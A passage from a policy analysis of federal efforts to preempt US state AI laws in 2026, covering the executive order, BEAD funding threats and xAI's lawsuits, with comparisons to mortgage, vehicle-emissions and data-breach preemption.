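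The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal preemption move since December 2025 and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents, but an agency can displace state law when Congress has given it the power to make rules on the subject, as a bank regulator did in 2004. Congress has given no agency that power over AI in general, which is an obstacle for the White House.

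Trump's order works through powers federal officials already have. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the FTC to explain how its ban on deceptive practices would override state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The FTC published its proposed explanation in July 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that, under the proposal, the agency would pursue companies that secretly steer their systems towards aims, including ideological ones, that users neither ask for nor reasonably expect. So a lender that secretly adjusted its model's predictions because a state required it could in theory be deceiving its customers. Disclosing the adjustment would avoid that charge and still let the lender obey the state.

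The digital-rights group EFF (2026) and its allies told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. They also argued that judging whether AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A policy statement mainly announces how an agency interprets the law. If a company relied on the FTC's statement to ignore a state law, a court would still have to decide whether the agency had interpreted its powers correctly.

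The threat to withhold money concerns BEAD, a programme that Congress gave $42.45 billion in 2021 to extend fast internet service. About half remains after states paid for their building projects. As quoted by Lawfare, the order bars states with onerous AI laws from receiving this remaining money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", a qualification that may matter a great deal.

In 1987, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Congress had written that condition, and it was clearly connected to road safety. The president added the AI condition on BEAD broadband funds, five months after the Senate removed a similar one. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* describes two further doubts: whether AI laws are related closely enough to broadband,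 and whether the threat to withhold funds coerces the states. The order tries to establish the connection to broadband by asking officials to describe how fragmented AI rules undermine the networks that BEAD pays for.

No court has considered the condition, because officials have not written it. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the agency that runs BEAD postponed guidance due on 11 March 2026. StateScoop reported that a notice in September covered some uses of the leftover money but still not the part at stake. The Commerce Department also missed its March deadline for the list of onerous laws.

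### The Justice Department's two cases

The Justice Department announced its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. By early December, the department's only known actions against state AI laws were joining one case and filing a statement in another, both brought by xAI.

The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's was the only state AI law the executive order named. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. In the department's view, a company whose hiring tool recommended fewer applicants of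 one race would feel pressure to adjust the results by race, even if no court had found the original results unlawful.

The department's press release didn't mention the task force. Its complaint also left out interstate commerce, the basis of the White House's usual objection to state AI laws. The court docket suggests this was because of how the federal government joined the case. The judge admitted it under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which entitles it to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. A claim that conflicting state laws burden interstate commerce would not have given it that right.

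Colorado and xAI jointly asked for a pause, and on 27 April the magistrate judge granted a matching request from the federal government without deciding whether Colorado's AI law was valid. The law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the order as blocking enforcement, which could be mistaken for a defeat for the state. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows no ruling on the law's validity by mid-November.

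The pause also covers the law that replaced the 2024 act. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its detailed rules to ask for an injunction. The order bars the attorney general from acting on any violation, by xAI or anyone else, that happens before the judge rules on that request or in the 14 days afterwards. If the judge ruled in June 2027, a landlord who hid the role of software in rejecting a tenant that January would apparently face no state penalty. The federal government has therefore helped delay a state AI law, though it hasn't won any argument about it.

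The Justice Department had less success in Minnesota, where xAI is challenging the ban on tools that make realistic nude images of people. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department filed a statement on 18 August but took no side on whether the judge should suspend the ban. The department argued that the ban goes further than federal law, which covers only people who act knowingly and exempts matters of public concern. It said the ban could apply to an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

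The criticism of the drafting may be fair, but a state law that goes further than a federal one normally stands unless Congress meant to exclude it or companies can't obey both. On 4 September the judge refused X.AI's request to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He wrote that the public interest and the likely harms strongly favored the state (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Legislators had passed the ban by 197 votes to 1.

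xAI's suit against California may matter more than either, though the federal government has no known part in it. The company objects to a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and it has appealed after failing to get the law suspended. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the result depends on how strictly the judges apply the First Amendment. California wants them to ask only whether the law has a reasonable basis. xAI wants the strictest test, which few laws survive, and a broad ruling in its favour could threaten the frontier laws of all three states.

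A First Amendment ruling in xAI's favor would bind Congress too, because the amendment limits federal laws as much as state ones. The safety reports that the FRONTIER Act would require could face the same challenge. Companies would then be free of the patchwork of state rules, but Congress would have trouble replacing it with a federal disclosure rule. Lawyers on California's side think xAI will probably lose.

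### What pressure did without a law

The White House has affected pending state bills more than enacted laws. In March 2026 Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, told a committee that his bill on frontier models and companion chatbots was "dear to my heart". Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed everything about frontier models. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention and says frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed after federal pressure.

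Some Missouri legislators hesitated over an AI liability bill because they feared losing $900 million in broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Even a one-in-ten chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of $90 million, and the bill would bring in nothing comparable. *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) describes a similar retreat in May. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia's legislators also held back.

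The missing guidance probably made the threat more effective. Missouri's legislators could not check whether their bill counted as "onerous" because nobody had defined the word. States also had no final rule to challenge in court, so a legally doubtful threat could keep working for a long time if the government never carried it out.

Federal pressure didn't work everywhere. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026), and Illinois passed its frontier law almost unanimously. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the AP. Most of the states that gave way have Republican legislatures, which have political as well as financial reasons to avoid a fight with Trump. Brennen's count showed no simple link between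 the laws a state enacted and the BEAD broadband money it stood to lose, so party loyalty and private lobbying may have mattered more.

The pressure also changed which subjects states took up. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children, and bills on companion chatbots kept advancing. So far, only California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier models, and Tennessee might have joined them without the pressure. The pressure has therefore reduced overlap among frontier laws, where overlap already cost companies little, but has done little to reduce it among chatbot laws, which differ more from each other.

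### Mortgages after 2004

In 1999, North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending, meaning home loans on terms likely to ruin the borrower, and other states followed. These laws typically targeted loans with very high interest or fees. They limited penalties for early repayment on these loans, and some required the lender to check that the borrower could afford the loan.

In January 2004 the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, declared that such state laws no longer applied to those banks. It replaced them with a short federal rule that barred national banks from lending mainly on the value of the house without regard to whether the borrower could repay. In the terms used for AI, this was a ceiling with a thin federal rule beneath it. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws.

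Because the change applied only to some lenders in some states, economists could separate its effect from the general housing boom. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, a 2017 article by Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani in the *Review of Financial Studies*, did this. Suppose national banks make half the home loans in one county and a tenth in another. If both counties are in a state with a predatory-lending law, the OCC's decision should increase lending more in the first county. In a state without such a law, the decision should make no difference. The article compared the lending gaps between such counties in both kinds of state, before and after 2004.

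"Credit-Induced Boom and Bust" found that the 2004 federal preemption of state predatory-lending laws for national banks increased yearly lending by about 11% from 2004 to 2006. House prices rose roughly three percentage points a year faster, and employment in local services such as shops and restaurants grew by about 2%. Lending, prices and employment then fell sharply. Borrowers missed fewer payments during the boom, perhaps because they could easily refinance or sell, but missed more during the bust.

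In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, Lei Ding and three colleagues compared mortgages from lenders that the OCC had freed from state law with mortgages from lenders that it had not, before and after the change. In states with strong laws, the freed lenders' mortgages became riskier and more likely to default.

Neither study shows that preemption caused the financial crisis. The OCC's defenders point out that lenders it didn't supervise made most of the riskiest loans, and those lenders were still subject to state law. The extra credit also helped some people buy homes they could afford. But both studies found that the state laws had noticeably reduced lending, including some of the kind they were meant to prevent.

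The OCC also kept state officials from supervising national banks, and in 2007 the Supreme Court extended this protection to mortgage companies the banks owned. State attorneys general who saw bad loans at those companies had few ways to act. In 2010, after the crash, Congress removed the protection from these companies and made it harder for the OCC to override state consumer laws.

### Two standards for cars

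In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles but made an exception for California, which had severe smog and had already begun to regulate. California has to ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The agency must grant it unless California's standards are less protective overall than the federal ones, the state doesn't need its own standards, or carmakers can't reasonably meet them in the time allowed.

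Under the 1967 law, California is the only state that can write its own standards. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards, and a car that meets the stricter one can usually be sold everywhere. Without the law, they could face 51, one from each state and one from the federal government.

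This preserved some of the experimentation Brandeis wanted. California set the first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2004, other states copied them, and in 2010 the federal government adopted national standards that were about as strict. Carmakers could watch one state to see what the federal rule would probably require.

Since 2025 the arrangement has partly broken down. California had obtained a waiver for a rule that would end most sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and about a dozen other states had adopted the rule or planned to. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling this waiver and two others for trucks. Congress used a law that lets it cancel recent agency rules by simple majority, although the Government Accountability Office had concluded that a waiver isn't a rule. That law forbids the EPA to issue substantially the same waivers again without new legislation.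 California and ten other states sued the day Trump signed the resolutions.

The federal side of the bargain weakened too. In July 2025 Congress reduced the penalty for missing federal fuel-economy standards to zero. In February 2026 the EPA repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles but maintained that states still may not set their own. If that position holds, carmakers will face neither federal nor state greenhouse gas standards. Congress made the 1967 bargain on the assumption that the federal government would keep regulating, and never specified what should happen if it stopped.

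### Fifty laws on data breaches

No general federal law requires companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. California passed the first state law requiring this in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. In autumn 2004 ChoicePoint, a data broker based in Georgia, discovered that it had sold personal records to criminals. In February 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. After attorneys general in other states protested, it notified about 110,000 more people elsewhere. Other legislatures soon copied California, and by 2018 every state had such a law.

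Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the staggered dates to test whether these laws worked. In a 2011 article, they compared identity-theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

That benefit is modest and uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no clear effect. But the comparison may understate the benefit, because a law in one state can also protect people in others, as with ChoicePoint. The laws also let people know that someone had their data, which a count of thefts doesn't measure.

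State data-breach laws form a patchwork much like the one AI companies fear. Colorado and Florida give companies 30 days to notify people, while Delaware gives them 60. California requires the notice to say what happened, but Massachusetts forbids companies from describing the nature of the breach in notices to its residents. A company that loses data about residents of both states therefore has to send two different letters. This inconsistency has lasted for years, but companies can comply without making a separate product for each state.

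Since 2005, Congress has considered many bills to replace state data breach notification laws and has passed none. Companies wanted a single standard, but in 2015, 47 attorneys general asked Congress not to displace stronger state laws. Health care shows that a federal minimum was possible. Since 2009, federal rules have required hospitals to tell patients about a breach within 60 days. States can require faster notice, and a hospital that meets a state's 30-day deadline also meets the federal one.

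### Ceiling, floor and moratorium for AI

The mortgage evidence suggests that the effect of preemption depends on what the state law restricted. Predatory-lending laws restricted loans directly, so removing them led to more loans. The three frontier AI laws mostly require documents and reports, so preempting them would probably not lead to many more models. Companies would save some staff time, and the public would lose some information. Preempting a law that bans a product, such as Illinois's law on therapy chatbots, would be much more like the mortgage case. More people would get the service, and some of them would suffer the harm that the state had tried to prevent.

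Who may enforce the federal rule also matters. The OCC displaced state laws and kept state supervisors out, so few other officials could act if it missed something. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, states would have lost their own rules on catastrophic risk but could have sued to enforce the federal ones. That form of preemption would be safer, provided the federal rules were worth enforcing.

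Congress could compromise between a ceiling and a floor by following the car arrangement. It could set a national standard for frontier developers, let one state write a stricter one, and allow other states to copy that state's standard word for word. A developer would face at most two sets of rules. This would reduce paperwork more reliably than the floor in Trahan's revision, which could leave several stricter state laws in force, and it would avoid arguments over which of many state laws protects people more.

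An exception that allowed a second standard would fit disclosure rules better than rules on training, because a developer can't make a separate version for each standard as easily as a carmaker can. Congress would also have to protect the exception better than it protected California's waivers. It could write the second standard's legal status into the statute, so that the standard needed no agency's approval, and provide that states regain their powers if the federal standard is repealed or left without penalties. A later Congress could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

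A federal floor has worked best for consistency where meeting the stricter rule also satisfies the weaker one, as with hospitals' deadlines. It would work less well for rules like those on breach letters, where one state requires what another forbids. A floor therefore suits AI rules on reporting deadlines, audits and the minimum contents of safety plans. Where rules conflict directly, as they do on therapy chatbots, Congress would have to settle the conflict or accept that companies will sell different products in different states.

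Judging by the history of data-breach notice laws, a moratorium would be the worst form of preemption. If Congress had imposed a ten-year moratorium on these laws when California's took effect in July 2003, it would have lasted until July 2013. By then 46 states had passed such laws, and Congress had still not passed a general one. Under the moratorium, most people whose data was stolen in those years would have had no legal right to be told. Supporters of a moratorium on AI laws can reply that Congress would have acted if the states had not. But companies' main reason to lobby for a federal law was to avoid having to follow fifty state laws, and a moratorium would have removed that reason.

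The three-year moratorium in the June draft is much less risky than a ten-year one, but three years is short enough for early results to mislead. Someone who reviewed the OCC's decision at the end of 2006 would have found more lending, higher house prices and fewer missed payments, and might well have recommended making the decision permanent. An AI moratorium could look just as successful if the harm it allowed was rare or slow to appear.

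Congress could reduce this danger by making any moratorium on state AI laws end after a year unless a federal rule had taken effect. Companies that wanted a single standard would then have a reason to help write it. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have removed that reason, because companies would have had ten years without state AI laws whether or not Congress passed its own.
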